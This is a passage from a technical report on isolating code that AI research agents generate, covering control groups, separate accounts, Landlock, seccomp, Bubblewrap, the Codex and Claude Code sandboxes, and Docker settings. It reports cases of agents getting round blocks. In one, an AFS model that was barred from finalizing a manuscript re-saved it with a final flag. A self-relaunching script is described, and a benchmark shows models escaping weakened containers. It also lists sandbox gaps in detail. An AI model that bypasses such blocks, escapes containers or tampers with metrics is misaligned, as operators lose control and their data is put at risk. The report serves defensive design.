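A control group is more dependable. New processes inherit their parent's membership, and a process can move to another control group only if it has permission to change that group's files. Linux 5.14 and later can kill all members of a control group with one command. On most distributions, systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, can create a control group for an experiment and run the experiment in it. It can also limit the experiment's running time (`RuntimeMaxSec`), memory (`MemoryMax`) and number of processes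 (`TasksMax`).

Each user normally has a personal systemd instance, which needs no administrator rights. Control group limits set through it stop a runaway script, but hostile code under the same account could avoid them by using that instance to start another process outside the group.

### Caps on memory, process count and disk

Linux has an older kind of memory limit that applies to each process separately, so it is of little use for a script with many helper processes. With a limit of 12 GB per process, the eight 10 GB data loaders described earlier would each stay under the limit, although together they exceed the machine's memory. A control group instead caps the total memory used by all the processes in it. If the total exceeds the cap and the kernel cannot free enough memory, the kernel kills processes inside the group, and the controlling program outside it survives.

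Four parallel workers on the example machine could each have a memory cap of 14 GB, for a total of 56 GB. This leaves 8 GB for the controlling program and the owner's other work. The cap does not cover GPU memory, so one worker can still use all of it and make the other three crash.

A cap on processes needs to be generous, because the kernel also counts threads, the parallel strands of work within one process. A script that trains a network can easily have dozens. Suppose each copy of the relaunching script has 20 threads and the cap is 500. The kernel then blocks new processes after 25 copies, which use about 25 GB of memory, and the machine remains usable. The older limit on processes per user would also count the owner's browser and editor, so it is hard to set correctly on a shared account.

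Control groups do not cap disk space, but a quota enforced by the file system can limit how much an account or, on some file systems, a folder can use. An account quota is practical only if experiments have their own account, because a quota for the host user would also count the owner's files. The operator can also create a file system of fixed size and use it as the process directory. If that size is 50 GB, the script from the checkpoint example fails after 250 checkpoints. The model then receives a disk-full error and can correct the code.

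A size limit on one folder does not cover files that the script writes elsewhere through an absolute path, so it must be combined with a rule that the experiment can write only to that folder. Finished runs also add up, and twelve full folders of 50 GB each would take all 600 GB on the example machine. Scripts can fill the disk even with a short time limit. At one checkpoint per second, a script with a 300-second limit leaves 60 GB behind, and ten such scripts fill the disk.

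### AutoResearchClaw's local mode

The paper on *AutoResearchClaw* states that all generated code runs in Docker containers, but a March 2026 version of the project's README lists four modes for experiments: `simulated`, `sandbox`, `docker` and `ssh_remote`. The README's minimum configuration for new users selects `sandbox`, and its only other setting for this mode is the path to a Python interpreter in a virtual environment.

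The full list of settings for `sandbox` also includes a list of allowed imports, a memory limit of 4,096 MB and a switch for experiments that need a GPU. None of them controls access to files or the network, and the network policy belongs to the `docker` mode. `sandbox` therefore appears to run the script directly on the host, under the host user's account, with less isolation than its name suggests. The memory limit works only if the software passes it to the kernel, which an operator can check by running a harmless script that tries to use 5 GB.

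A virtual environment lets two experiments use different versions of the same library, so an installation for one does not break the other. Missing packages are a problem for research agents, and *AutoResearchClaw* lists them among the recurring causes of its failed runs. But a virtual environment does not restrict which files a script can open.

The README's instructions do not fully separate even the packages. The user creates a virtual environment called `.venv`, installs AutoResearchClaw in it and then sets the same environment's interpreter as the one for experiments, so the controlling program and the generated code share one set of packages. If an experiment replaces a library there, the controlling program will load the changed library the next time it starts. A second virtual environment for experiments would prevent such an accident, but hostile code could still write to the first.

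The same instructions tell the user to put the model API key in an environment variable, which experiments may inherit, and to start the system with automatic approval. Automatic approval skips human review of the selected literature, the experiment design and the quality of the final paper. Restoring these reviews would not add a review of the code, which the system writes after the design review and runs before the paper review.

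### AutoResearchClaw's static code check

*AutoResearchClaw* also inspects each script before running it. The check first turns the text into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the program's statements. A simple text search could confuse `model.eval()`, which switches a PyTorch network from training to testing, with `eval`, the Python function that runs text as code, but the two look different in a syntax tree.

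| Part of the check | What it rejects or reports | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Code that is not valid Python | Avoids wasted runs |
| Forbidden functions | `os.system`, `os.popen`, `subprocess.run`, `shutil.rmtree` | Stops scripts from starting other programs or deleting whole folders |
| Forbidden built-in functions | `eval`, `exec`, `compile`, `__import__` | Stops scripts from running text as code or importing modules indirectly |
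| Forbidden modules | `subprocess`, `socket`, `http`, `urllib`, `requests`, `ftplib`, `smtplib`, `ctypes`, `signal` | Stops other programs, network connections, direct calls to compiled code, and alarms |
| Import allowlist | Any module not on the list | Keeps out unfamiliar libraries |

The list of forbidden functions would have caught some of the 2024 incidents. A script that relaunches itself usually does so through one of these functions, and a Python script sets alarms through the `signal` module. The check takes a fraction of a second and uses no GPU time. It is useful for catching a model's unintentional mistakes, and it can give the model a precise error message to work from.

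The check classifies some violations as errors, which block the run, and others as warnings, which go into a log. A log entry helps only if somebody reads it in time, so a warning may achieve little. In one fully automatic *AutoResearchClaw* project, the system compared eight ways of testing a model on small samples, and all eight returned identical zeros. A different automatic check flagged this, but the run continued and ended in a paper that scored 4 out of 10.

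A list of forbidden calls cannot serve as a boundary, because a script can achieve the same effect in many ways and the list covers only a few. If `shutil.rmtree` is blocked, a model can still clear a folder by deleting the files one by one. It may do this without any bad intent, while trying to fix the error from the blocked call.

The check also covers only the text of the script, while most of an experiment runs inside libraries such as PyTorch, which can themselves read files, start processes and load more code. A filter may block one module and miss another, or allow a package whose internal code gives access to the forbidden function. NVIDIA makes this point in an article for developers and concludes that filters and restricted versions of Python "are rarely sufficient and can usually be bypassed".

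Computer scientists have proved that no program can decide, for every possible script, whether that script will ever perform a given action, such as opening a certain file. Any code check that always gives an answer must therefore reject some harmless scripts or accept some harmful ones.

The code check cannot forbid some dangerous operations because experiments need them. An experiment has to open files to read its data and save its results, so Python's `open()` is not on the list of forbidden calls. The check could reject suspicious paths written in the code, but a program can also build a path while it runs. The kernel receives the complete path when the program requests the file, so access should be blocked there.

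The assistant described in *Sandbox* also checks imports and function calls inside the child process. These checks have a related weakness, because they share memory with the generated code, which may be able to alter them. Limits that the parent has asked the kernel to apply do not have this problem.

A strict allowlist can also block useful work. The README's example import allowlist contains `math`, `random`, `json`, `csv`, `numpy`, `torch` and `sklearn`, but not `os`, which Python scripts commonly use to create folders. If the check treated importing `os` as an error, it would have rejected the most obvious fix for the missing output folder in 2024. A sandbox with a writable working area would have allowed that fix.

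## Restricting an experiment on the same machine without a container

Linux offers two ways to keep an experiment process away from the owner's files without a container. The operator can run the process under a different account, so that ordinary file permissions restrict it, or attach extra restrictions to the process as it starts. Either way, the process still runs on the host and can use its GPU, datasets and packages. The two methods work well together because each covers gaps in the other.

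### A second account for experiments

Unix systems have used separate accounts since the 1970s to protect people who share a computer from each other, and the same permissions can restrict a program. On the example machine, an administrator creates an account named `experiment` that owns only the experiment files. When the experiment runs under that account, the kernel blocks it from reading the SSH key.

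The controlling program can't start a process under another account on its own. The administrator can write a system service, a file that tells systemd to run a given script as `experiment`. A rule for `sudo`, the tool for running commands with another account's rights, can allow the host user to start only that service. The service does not inherit the controlling program's environment variables, so the model API key in them isn't passed to the script. The service also has to enforce the time limit, because Linux does not let one ordinary account send signals to another's processes. systemd can end the whole control group because it runs as root.

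| Item in the inventory | Access from the `experiment` account |
|---|---|
| SSH key and cloud token | None, if other accounts cannot open the home folder |
| Environment variables | None of the host user's |
| Other projects and earlier results | Normally no changes; reading depends on their permissions |
| Start-up scripts and the agent's own files | Normally no changes |
| Other processes | No signals and no access to their memory; their command lines stay visible |
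| Local services | Full access where a service asks for no password |
| Shared drive | Whatever the server allows an unfamiliar account |
| Docker daemon | None, as long as the account stays out of the `docker` group |

Read access needs the most attention, because new files on Linux are usually readable by every account and often only a closed parent folder protects them. Some distributions create home folders that other accounts can open, which the owner can change with `chmod 700 ~`. Permissions on a second disk also need checking. If the owner passes a key to a program on its command line, every account can normally see the key while the program runs.

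Closing the home folder also shuts the experiment out of any datasets and virtual environments stored there, so the operator must move them, for example to `/srv/experiments`. The operator can give a group containing both accounts read access to the data and packages and write access to the run folders. By default, the host user can read but not delete the contents of subfolders that `experiment` creates. The operator can fix this by setting `UMask=0002` in the service and marking the run folders so that new files inherit the shared group.

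NVIDIA's driver usually lets every account use the GPU, while AMD cards usually require an account to be in the `render` group. Either way, the accounts share the card's memory, and an experiment can crash the owner's GPU job.

A separate account does not restrict network access, and parallel experiments under the same account can overwrite each other's results. A flaw in the kernel could also give any account root access.

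### Restrictions that a process cannot remove

Linux also lets an ordinary process give up rights for itself and for everything it starts. The launcher, the small program that starts the experiment, applies these restrictions before the process loads any generated code. macOS has a similar mechanism, and on both systems the kernel enforces the restrictions.

| Mechanism | What the launcher declares | Can the code undo it? | Main gap |
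|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock | Kinds of action to control, and the folders or ports where they stay permitted | No, it can only add restrictions | Actions missing from the declaration stay open |
| seccomp | Requests to the kernel that it should allow or refuse | No, it can only add filters | It cannot tell one file path from another |
| Bubblewrap | Host folders to show, and whether each is writable | No, it cannot return to the host's view | Everything in a visible folder is open to reading |
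| Apple sandbox profile | Operations to allow or deny, by path or network destination | No | It does not cap memory or the number of processes |

According to *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), part of the Linux kernel's documentation, a program first lists the kinds of action to control, such as reading files or connecting to a network port. The kernel then denies these actions except where a rule permits them. A rule for a folder also covers the files and folders inside it. Landlock doesn't restrict unlisted actions, except for moving files between folders, which always needs a rule. A process can have up to 16 such sets of rules. All of them must permit an action, and the ordinary file permissions still apply.

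The protection therefore depends on what H contains. Suppose the launcher on the example machine lists both reading and writing in H, permits reading in `/usr` and the dataset folder, and permits both in the folder for run 42. A script that tries to open the SSH key gets an error. If the launcher lists only writing, the same script can read the key, although it still cannot write outside its folder.

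The first version of Landlock, in Linux 5.13, could restrict only access to files. Later versions added restrictions on TCP ports (version 4), signals to outside processes (version 6), sockets that have a file path, such as the Docker daemon's (version 9), and UDP (version 10). On a kernel that predates version 9, a script running under an account in the `docker` group can still reach the Docker daemon from inside Landlock. The port rules can't restrict which addresses a script connects to, so a script allowed to use port 443 can reach nearly every website.

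Salaün also lists actions that Landlock can't yet restrict, including changing a file's permissions and checking whether a file exists. A restricted script could therefore make the host user's private files readable to others if it ran under that user's account, but not if it ran under the `experiment` account, because only a file's owner can change its permissions. Landlock also doesn't restrict files that are already open when it takes effect, so the launcher has to close them first.

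Salaün recommends a "best-effort" approach, in which a program applies whatever restrictions the running kernel supports. The sample code continues if Landlock is missing. This makes sense for a trusted program, where the aim is some extra protection on every user's computer. A launcher for unread code should fail closed, refusing to run the code if it can't apply the restrictions, because the operator allows the code to run only under those restrictions.

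A seccomp filter checks each system call (a request to the kernel) and allows it, refuses it or ends the process. It suits switching off whole functions, such as network connections or the debugging interface. Before installing a filter, an ordinary process must set a flag called `no_new_privs`, which Landlock also requires. According to OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, a set of notes on the Codex source code, the flag can't be unset while the process is running. The flag stops a process from gaining rights through programs such as `sudo`, so the experiment can't use `sudo` even if the host user can run it without a password.

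Bubblewrap starts with an empty file system, and the launcher adds host folders to it one at a time, so the script can't see the rest of the disk. This protects secrets better than a list of forbidden paths, unless the launcher adds the whole disk as a read-only folder, as some tools do for convenience. Bubblewrap can also give the script a separate process list, which lets the launcher end all the script's processes together.

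Bubblewrap normally depends on user namespaces, in which an ordinary process gets administrator-like rights over its own view of the system. These rights expose more of the kernel's code to attack. Anthropic warns in the Claude Code documentation that, by default, Ubuntu 24.04 and later prevent Bubblewrap from creating user namespaces. If `sysctl kernel.apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_userns` returns 1, an administrator has to add an exception for Bubblewrap.

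On macOS, the `sandbox-exec` command runs a program under a text profile that the system's Seatbelt framework enforces. Apple marks the command as deprecated and publishes no full guide to the profile language, but Codex and Claude Code both use Seatbelt.

Prasakis groups Landlock, Bubblewrap and Seatbelt with containers because they all share the host's kernel. He considers containers weaker than small virtual machines, but says that whether they are weaker or stronger than Seatbelt depends on the attacks one has in mind. The GPU driver adds to the risk for machine learning, because most of the driver runs inside the kernel and a training script has to be able to send it requests.

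### The execution boundary in a research agent

*Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) describes AFS, a research agent for projects that run for tens of hours with a person present only occasionally. Every command the model triggers goes through one function. The caller passes it a set of writable folders, and the command starts only if a sandbox can restrict writes to those folders. The developers also scan the source code for other places that start processes, since a single overlooked one would bypass the sandbox.

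An incident in AFS shows why second routes around a restriction are a concern. The system blocked the model from marking a manuscript as final because a review had asked for changes. The model then saved the manuscript again with a flag marking it as final, and recorded that it had done so because of the block. The incident did not involve file access, but a model that receives "permission denied" may respond the same way.

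The boundary has four invariants, or conditions that should always hold:

- Commands write only where they are allowed to.
- Network access and project data are never available to a command together.
- A runaway command cannot take down the host.
- The system keeps a record of the environment in which a command ran.

Before relying on a sandbox mechanism, AFS tests it with a probe that tries to write a file and open a connection, then reports the results. On an Ubuntu machine that blocks user namespaces, Bubblewrap can be installed but unable to create a sandbox. Checking whether Bubblewrap is installed would miss this problem, but running the probe inside it would reveal it.

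Each part of the agent works in its own folder within a larger project that it must not otherwise change, so AFS builds the write permissions in layers. It first allows writing broadly, then denies it for the whole project, then allows it in the folders that belong to the current part, and finally denies it for any data that Git, the version-control program, keeps in those folders. The last layer matters because Git can run scripts stored in that data the next time the owner uses Git. The design is safer if the first layer is narrow, because whatever it allows outside the project stays writable.

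On Linux, AFS nests a resource limit, a separate view of the file system and a kernel restriction on writing. On macOS, a sandbox profile controls writing and network access. AFS can also enforce a time limit there and end a group of processes, but it does not cap memory or the number of processes. The script from the first AI Scientist that kept relaunching itself could therefore exhaust a Mac's memory.

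AFS always refuses to run an experiment if it cannot enforce the write boundary. If it cannot enforce another condition, it records the gap and may continue, depending on the operator's configuration. Continuing is reasonable for memory caps, because otherwise AFS could not run on a Mac. It is more questionable for network restrictions, given how AFS treats secrets.

The command receives the host's environment variables except those whose names mark them as credentials. This filter would remove `OPENAI_API_KEY` but could miss a password inside a variable called `DATABASE_URL`. The paper's description of the boundary mentions no limit on reading files, so a command could presumably open the SSH key. The network ban would stop the command from sending the key away, but the command could still copy it into a log or a result file. If the network ban failed and AFS continued, nothing in the described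 boundary would keep the key on the machine. Starting with an empty environment and a short list of readable folders would be safer.

AFS is particularly good at informing the model of its limits. The tool description that the model reads while planning includes the limits on time and resources. If a command reaches a limit, the error message identifies the resource and indicates whether it is safe to try again. This gives the model less reason to treat a timeout as a bug, as the model in the first AI Scientist may have done. The paper's value lies in the design, since it reports no benchmark and no test of the boundary against hostile code.

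### Sandlock and the cost of checking

Wang and Zheng built Sandlock from Landlock and seccomp. The kernel enforces every rule that can be set before the script starts, such as which folders the script may read. A supervisor process outside the sandbox handles decisions that depend on what the script does. For example, when the script tries to connect to a restricted address, the kernel pauses it while the supervisor checks the address and makes the connection. The supervisor uses its own copy of the address, so the script can't change it after the check.

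Sandlock needs no administrator rights, but it will not run if the kernel's Landlock version is below 6. It can also keep a script's file changes in a separate layer, which the controlling program can merge or discard afterwards. A mistaken deletion in that layer would leave the original files intact.

Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock's overhead on a workstation with a six-core processor. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. From start to finish, a command took about 44 times as long in Docker as in Sandlock. The database server Redis handled about 75,000 write requests per second with or without Sandlock, and about 76% of that rate in Docker. When the supervisor had to handle network messages, a round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20.

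The difference in start-up time matters for a coding agent that runs dozens of commands a minute, but much less for a research agent. If Docker takes 0.3 seconds to start, starting it for a hundred experiments takes 30 seconds of a ten-hour night. The stronger reason to choose Sandlock for experiments is that it requires neither a container image nor administrator rights.

Sandlock behaved as the policy required in the developers' ten checks of access rules and resource caps. None of the reported tests trained a network on a GPU, which could matter because Sandlock's memory limit counts the address space a script requests, and NVIDIA's software often reserves far more address space than it uses. Wang and Zheng say that control groups remain stronger against code that deliberately tries to exhaust memory, and they recommend small virtual machines for hostile code from many users.

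### The sandbox in Codex

Codex's sandbox is on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox typically limits the agent to the current workspace and turns off network access. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles. `:read-only` keeps commands from changing files, `:workspace` allows writing in the workspace and the system's temporary folders, and `:danger-full-access` removes the local restrictions.

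A separate setting determines whether Codex asks for approval. According to OpenAI, `on-request` makes Codex ask before going beyond the sandbox, and `never` turns these requests off. The `never` setting is safe for an unattended experiment only with a sandbox. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows only the read-only and workspace modes, and allows connections only under a managed network policy.

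If all runs share one workspace, the workspace limit still allows a script to overwrite earlier results or the evaluation code. The operator can avoid this by starting Codex in a new folder for each run. Zhu and colleagues found that the workspace mode also leaves most of the disk readable, so the operator has to restrict reading separately, for example with a custom profile or a second account.

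Descriptions of how Codex enforces its limits on Linux differ, probably because the software changed between them. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, says it uses Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block the network. Vaughan (2026) lists Landlock, seccomp and Bubblewrap. OpenOxide describes Landlock as a backup for machines without Bubblewrap, set to accept weaker protection on older kernels. Two machines with the same Codex settings may therefore have different protection, depending on their kernel and installed packages.

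### The sandbox in Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. According to Anthropic, once the user turns it on, shell commands and the processes they start can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Some files in the working folder stay protected, including shell start-up files and the scripts that Git runs automatically. Commands can reach the network only through a program outside the sandbox that checks the destination.

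By default, these commands can read nearly the whole computer, including files that contain credentials. The user can block particular files and variables, but there is no built-in list of them. The setting `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` blocks reads from the home folder and other places with user files, with some exceptions. This setting is better for experiments because few users can name every secret on their machine.

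Two further defaults weaken the sandbox when nobody is present. If the sandbox cannot start because a package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may rerun it outside, which normally requires a person's approval. The mode that bypasses permission prompts removes that requirement and also lets sandboxed commands connect to hosts the user has not approved.

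An operator who turns off prompts for an overnight run can therefore lose much of the sandbox's protection while the sandbox is still on. To prevent this, the operator has to set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true, `sandbox.allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false and `strictAllowlist` to true. The list of excluded commands, which run with the user's full access, should be empty. An excluded Python script in the working folder would be especially risky, because Claude could edit the script and run it outside the sandbox.

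The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, and the helper programs Claude Code starts have the user's full access. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime package puts the whole Claude Code process behind the same kind of boundary. Anthropic says sandboxing reduces risk but "is not a complete isolation boundary".

### A policy for the example machine

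The example machine already has a system service that runs experiments as the user `experiment`. systemd can apply most of the remaining restrictions through that service, using the same kernel features as Bubblewrap. Ubuntu's block on user namespaces does not stop it, because systemd has root access.

| Part of the machine | Rule | Setting in the service |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Run as `experiment`, with no way to gain rights | `User=experiment`, `NoNewPrivileges=yes` |
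| Home folders | Hidden | `ProtectHome=yes` |
| System files, datasets and packages | Read-only | `ProtectSystem=strict` |
| Run folders | Only the current one visible, and writable | `TemporaryFileSystem=` for the parent folder, `BindPaths=` for the run |
| Temporary files | A private folder that disappears after the run | `PrivateTmp=yes` |
| GPU | Only the card's own device files | `DevicePolicy=closed`, `DeviceAllow=` |
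| Network and local services | No network connections | `PrivateNetwork=yes` |
| Environment variables | A short fixed list | `Environment=` |

The same policy should include the caps on memory, processes, disk space and running time from the previous section, and a rule that nothing runs if a restriction is missing. The systemd manual warns that some of these settings may have no effect if the kernel lacks the necessary features, so the launcher should test the restrictions as AFS does, by trying a forbidden write and a connection before it loads the generated code.

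The policy leaves system files readable because Python and the GPU software need many of them. The operator should check that no system file contains a secret that every account can read. The research agent's own code and logs can stay in the owner's home folder, where the experiment can't read them.

### Signs that the policy is too strict

Many scientific packages store settings, compiled code or downloaded models in the home folder. If the home folder is hidden, these packages fail with errors such as "Permission denied" or "Read-only file system", often with `.cache` in the path. Setting the `HOME` variable to a subfolder of the run folder fixes most of these errors. If every run then takes an extra minute to start, a package is probably rebuilding its cache each time. The operator can supply a finished copy of the cache as read-only data.

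Temporary files cause less obvious failures. Wang and Zheng report that the main adjustment Sandlock needed for common tools was access to their temporary folders. Some scripts write a checkpoint to `/tmp` and then rename it into the results folder, which fails with a "cross-device link" error on Linux if the two folders are mounted separately. The script can avoid this by writing the temporary file in the run folder. PyTorch's data loaders also exchange data through `/dev/shm`, a folder held in memory, and may crash with a "bus error" if it is too small.

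Bubblewrap can create a new device folder with only a few standard entries, which do not include the GPU. Many scripts then train on the CPU without raising an error. An experiment that should take six minutes might run for hours and hit the time limit, and the model could reject the method as too slow or shrink the network to fit. The launcher should check whether PyTorch can find the GPU and stop the run if it cannot.

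On Linux, while a command runs, Claude Code's sandbox puts empty read-only files in place of protected settings files that do not exist yet. If the controlling program kills Claude Code at a time limit, these files can stay behind and prevent later sessions from saving settings. The `claude doctor` command lists the leftover files so that the user can delete them.

Repeated attempts to get around the same restriction are also a warning sign. The AFS developers require every refusal to include a permitted alternative, because they found that the model otherwise learns to get around the restriction. For example, "Cannot write to the home folder; save files in the current run's folder" is a better error message than "Permission denied".

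### Signs that the policy is too loose

If a script downloads a package during a run that should have no network access, the boundary is not working. It has also failed if the experiment's output contains a file listing from the owner's home folder or an environment variable that is not on the fixed list.

A separate account makes stray files easy to find, because the operator can search the whole disk for files owned by `experiment`. A file outside the run folders and the account's temporary space is a sign that some folder is writable by mistake. A crontab, the account's list of scheduled commands, is especially important to check for because its commands would run later without the service's restrictions. The administrator can block the account from scheduling jobs.

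Operators can also loosen a policy while fixing problems. Making the whole home folder visible to fix one missing cache exposes every project in it, and adding `experiment` to the `docker` group gives that account a way to gain root access. Each exception should cover only the folder or device the experiment needs. The operator should then rerun the launcher's probe, and occasionally the fuller tests described later in this report.

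## Choosing and configuring a container or a virtual machine

A single command can start a container with most of the restrictions that the previous section set up one by one. The container also has its own copy of the system files and packages, so an experiment can change them without affecting the host's. But a badly configured container can expose as much of the host as an ordinary child process does.

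### What starting a container does

Docker starts a container from an image, a read-only set of files that usually holds a small Linux system and the packages the program needs. The daemon downloads the image if the machine doesn't have it yet, adds an empty writable layer on top, and connects any bind mounts, which are host folders that the container can access. It then creates a process in new namespaces and a new control group, removes some of root's powers, installs a seccomp filter and runs the command.

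These steps do not boot a second operating system, and on a Linux host the experiment appears in the host's process list like any other program.

Docker's defaults suit a trusted web server better than code nobody has read. They don't limit memory or the number of processes, and they run the command as root unless the image or the operator specifies another user. A single option can also undo most of the isolation. `--privileged` gives the container nearly all of root's powers over the host, and mounting the home folder with write access lets a clean-up script delete everything in it.

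### The image

A digest, which is a hash of an image's contents, always identifies the same image, whereas the publisher can move a tag such as `python:3.12` to new contents at any time. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) uses a digest in a recommended sandbox configuration for Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. For a research agent, the digest also records which software versions produced a result.

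The image must not contain secrets, because the experiment can read every file in it. A key copied in while building the image stays in an earlier layer even if a later step deletes it.

One image can serve many experiments. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes a set-up where all tasks share an image of about 1.1 GB. Each container used about 50 MB of memory when idle and 200 MB at its peak, so 512 of them needed roughly 100 GB, or 5% of the server's memory. Those tasks were light, however, and a training script that needs 10 GB on the host needs about the same in a container, because the container doesn't run a second kernel.

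### The user ID

By default, a container doesn't translate user IDs. User 1000 in the container is user 1000 to the host's kernel, and root is user 0 in both. Docker removes many of root's powers, but by default root in the container can still ignore file permissions, so it can read and change anything in a writable mounted folder.

With ID remapping, the operator assigns the container a range of IDs that no account on the host uses, starting at a base *b*, and the kernel treats ID *c* in the container as *b* + *c* on the host. If *b* = 100,000, root in the container is user 100,000 on the host, where that user owns nothing. Root can still install packages inside the container because it is the administrator there.

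In the table, the host user has ID 1000. The last column assumes that the code reaches the host's files but keeps its ID.

| User in the container | ID on the host | Owner of new files in a mounted folder | Access to mounted folders | Damage if the boundary fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root, no remapping | 0 | Root; the host user may need administrator rights to delete them | Full, except for writing to read-only mounts | The whole machine |
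| Root, with remapping | 100,000 | An ID without an account | What permissions allow an unfamiliar account | What permissions allow an unfamiliar account |
| Unrelated ordinary user | For example, 1001 | That user | What permissions allow that user | What permissions allow that user |
| Host user | 1000 | Host user | The host user's, except for writing to read-only mounts | Everything in the host user's inventory |

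A flaw that gives the code control of the kernel makes the ID irrelevant, and the whole machine is exposed in all four cases.

Many guides recommend running the container under the host user's ID, because the user then owns the results and can open, move and delete them without further setup. However, if the operator mounts the wrong folder or the container software has a flaw, the code has the same rights on the host as that user.

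An unrelated ordinary ID is usually the better choice. On the example machine, the container can use the ID of the `experiment` account from the previous section, say 1001, and the ID of the group that account shares with the host user. `docker run` has no setting for the permissions of new files, so the command inside the container should begin with `umask 0002`. Some packages also fail because the image has no name for user 1001. Setting the `USER` environment variable usually fixes this.

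Docker's rootless mode also remaps IDs, but it can mislead operators because it normally maps root in the container to the host user's ID and only the other IDs to an unused range. A process that runs as root in a rootless container therefore has the host user's rights if it escapes the container. An operator who uses rootless mode should still run processes in the container as a non-root user.

### Bind mounts

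A mounted folder's only protections are its permissions and its read-only setting. The experiment needs write access only to the current run's folder. Datasets can be mounted read-only, and the home folder, the research agent's own files and the Docker socket should not be in the container at all. Code can still read and copy the files in a read-only mount, so it is not suitable for secrets.

If a host folder to be mounted does not exist, Docker's `-v` option creates an empty one owned by root, so a misspelled path gives the experiment an empty dataset. The `--mount` option is safer for unattended runs because Docker does not start the container if the folder is missing.

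The container's writable layer also uses space on the host's disk, and only some storage drivers and file systems support limiting its size. The operator can instead make the container's system files read-only with `--read-only`, provide a size-limited temporary folder in memory, and mount a run folder from a fixed-size file system.

### Privileges

Linux divides root's powers into about 40 capabilities, such as changing a file's owner or configuring the network. Docker gives a container 14 of them by default. An experiment that trains a neural network needs none of them, so the operator can remove them all with `--cap-drop ALL`. The `no-new-privileges` option sets the flag described in the previous section.

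Narasimha's configuration includes both of these, as well as an ordinary user, read-only system files, the default seccomp filter and resource limits. The list is sensible, but Narasimha reports no measurements of attacks or overhead to show how much each item adds.

### Resource caps and removal

Docker can cap total memory, the number of processes and the share of the processor, but it has no time limit. The controlling program has to measure the time and then stop the container by name with `docker kill`. If the program only kills its `docker run` command, the container keeps running, because the Docker daemon created it. When the container's first process ends, the kernel kills all the others in the container, including any that have left their process group.

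Docker's `--rm` option deletes the container and its writable layer when the run ends. The next experiment starts from the unchanged image, without packages or files from the last one. Files in mounted folders remain. Docker's log of the printed output is deleted with the container, so the controlling program must save the output during the run.

On the example machine, these choices lead to a command like this one:

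```
docker run --rm --name run-42 --network none --gpus all \
  --user 1001:2000 --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:exec,size=2g --shm-size 2g \
  --memory 14g --memory-swap 14g --pids-limit 500 --cpus 4 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/experiments/data,dst=/data,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/experiments/runs/42,dst=/work \
  --workdir /work --env HOME=/work --env USER=experiment \
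  IMAGE@sha256:DIGEST sh -c "umask 0002; python train.py"
```

Setting `--memory-swap` to the same value as `--memory` stops the container from swapping memory to disk. The administrator can keep the host user out of the `docker` group by putting the command in a system service that only root can edit, as in the previous section.

The service's caps on memory and running time do not apply to the container, because the daemon places it in a different control group. The caps have to be in the Docker command, and the service needs an `ExecStopPost=` line that runs `docker kill`.

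### AutoResearchClaw's container

The security appendix of *AutoResearchClaw* describes the container that its `docker` mode uses for each experiment.

| Setting | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Host user's UID and GID, not root | Results that the owner cannot delete, and root's power to ignore permissions | Code that gets out has all the owner's rights |
| 8 GB of memory | One script exhausting a larger machine | Several containers together, and GPU memory |
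| 2 GB of shared memory | Crashes in PyTorch's data loaders | Little; this setting is there for compatibility |
| Time limit, 300 to 600 seconds by default | Endless loops and stalled scripts | The total time of a long series of runs |
| Read-only datasets | A script corrupting data that later runs use | Reading and copying the data |
| Automatic removal (`--rm`) | Packages and files carrying over to the next run | Anything written to a mounted folder |

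The choice of user is the most debatable of these settings. The appendix emphasises that the container does not run as root, which is an improvement on Docker's default. On a workstation with one account, however, the container runs under the owner's ID, so only its restricted view of the disk protects the owner's files from the code. An unrelated ID would add a second barrier.

With the 8 GB cap, the script that kept relaunching itself in the first AI Scientist would run out of memory after about eight copies of 1 GB each, and the example machine would have 56 GB left. Eight such containers at once could still fill all 64 GB. The kernel counts the 2 GB of shared memory towards the container's 8 GB. Docker's 64 MB default for shared memory is too small for many PyTorch data loaders.

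The datasets are in `/opt/datasets` and include CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FashionMNIST, three standard collections of small images. aiming-lab's *AutoResearchClaw v0.2.0*, an earlier set of release notes, also lists MNIST, STL-10 and SVHN. The image contains more than 80 scientific packages, so many experiments don't need to install or download anything.

The appendix does not mention capabilities or limits on the number of processes, CPU use or disk use, and it does not list the folders that the container can write to. Without a disk limit, scripts can still fill the example machine's disk with checkpoints. `--rm` deletes these files afterwards if they are in the container's own layer, but not if they are in a mounted results folder.

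Capabilities matter because the container turns off its network during the run by changing firewall rules from the inside. An ordinary user can't do this, so some process in the container must have an administrative capability at that point. The appendix does not state whether generated code could also get that capability.

The list also doesn't include GPU access. The 25 machine learning topics in the paper's main benchmark run on a single processor core in under ten minutes, so the published results don't depend on a GPU. An operator who adds one for larger experiments will probably have to raise the memory and time limits too.

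The metrics are recorded by a read-only Python module, so a script cannot edit the module's file. But the script imports the module into its own process, where it can replace the module's functions in memory. The read-only setting therefore protects the file for later runs but does not guarantee that the metrics from any one script are correct.

### The shared kernel

Even a well-configured container sends its requests to the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which presents a system for running agents in small virtual machines, points out that a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all of them. Docker's default seccomp filter blocks a few dozen of the more than 300 system calls, and code in the container can try the rest. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues tested language models with SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford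 released in March 2026. Their paper, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, reports that the models could break out of containers with weaknesses added for the test. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that they found no new flaws.

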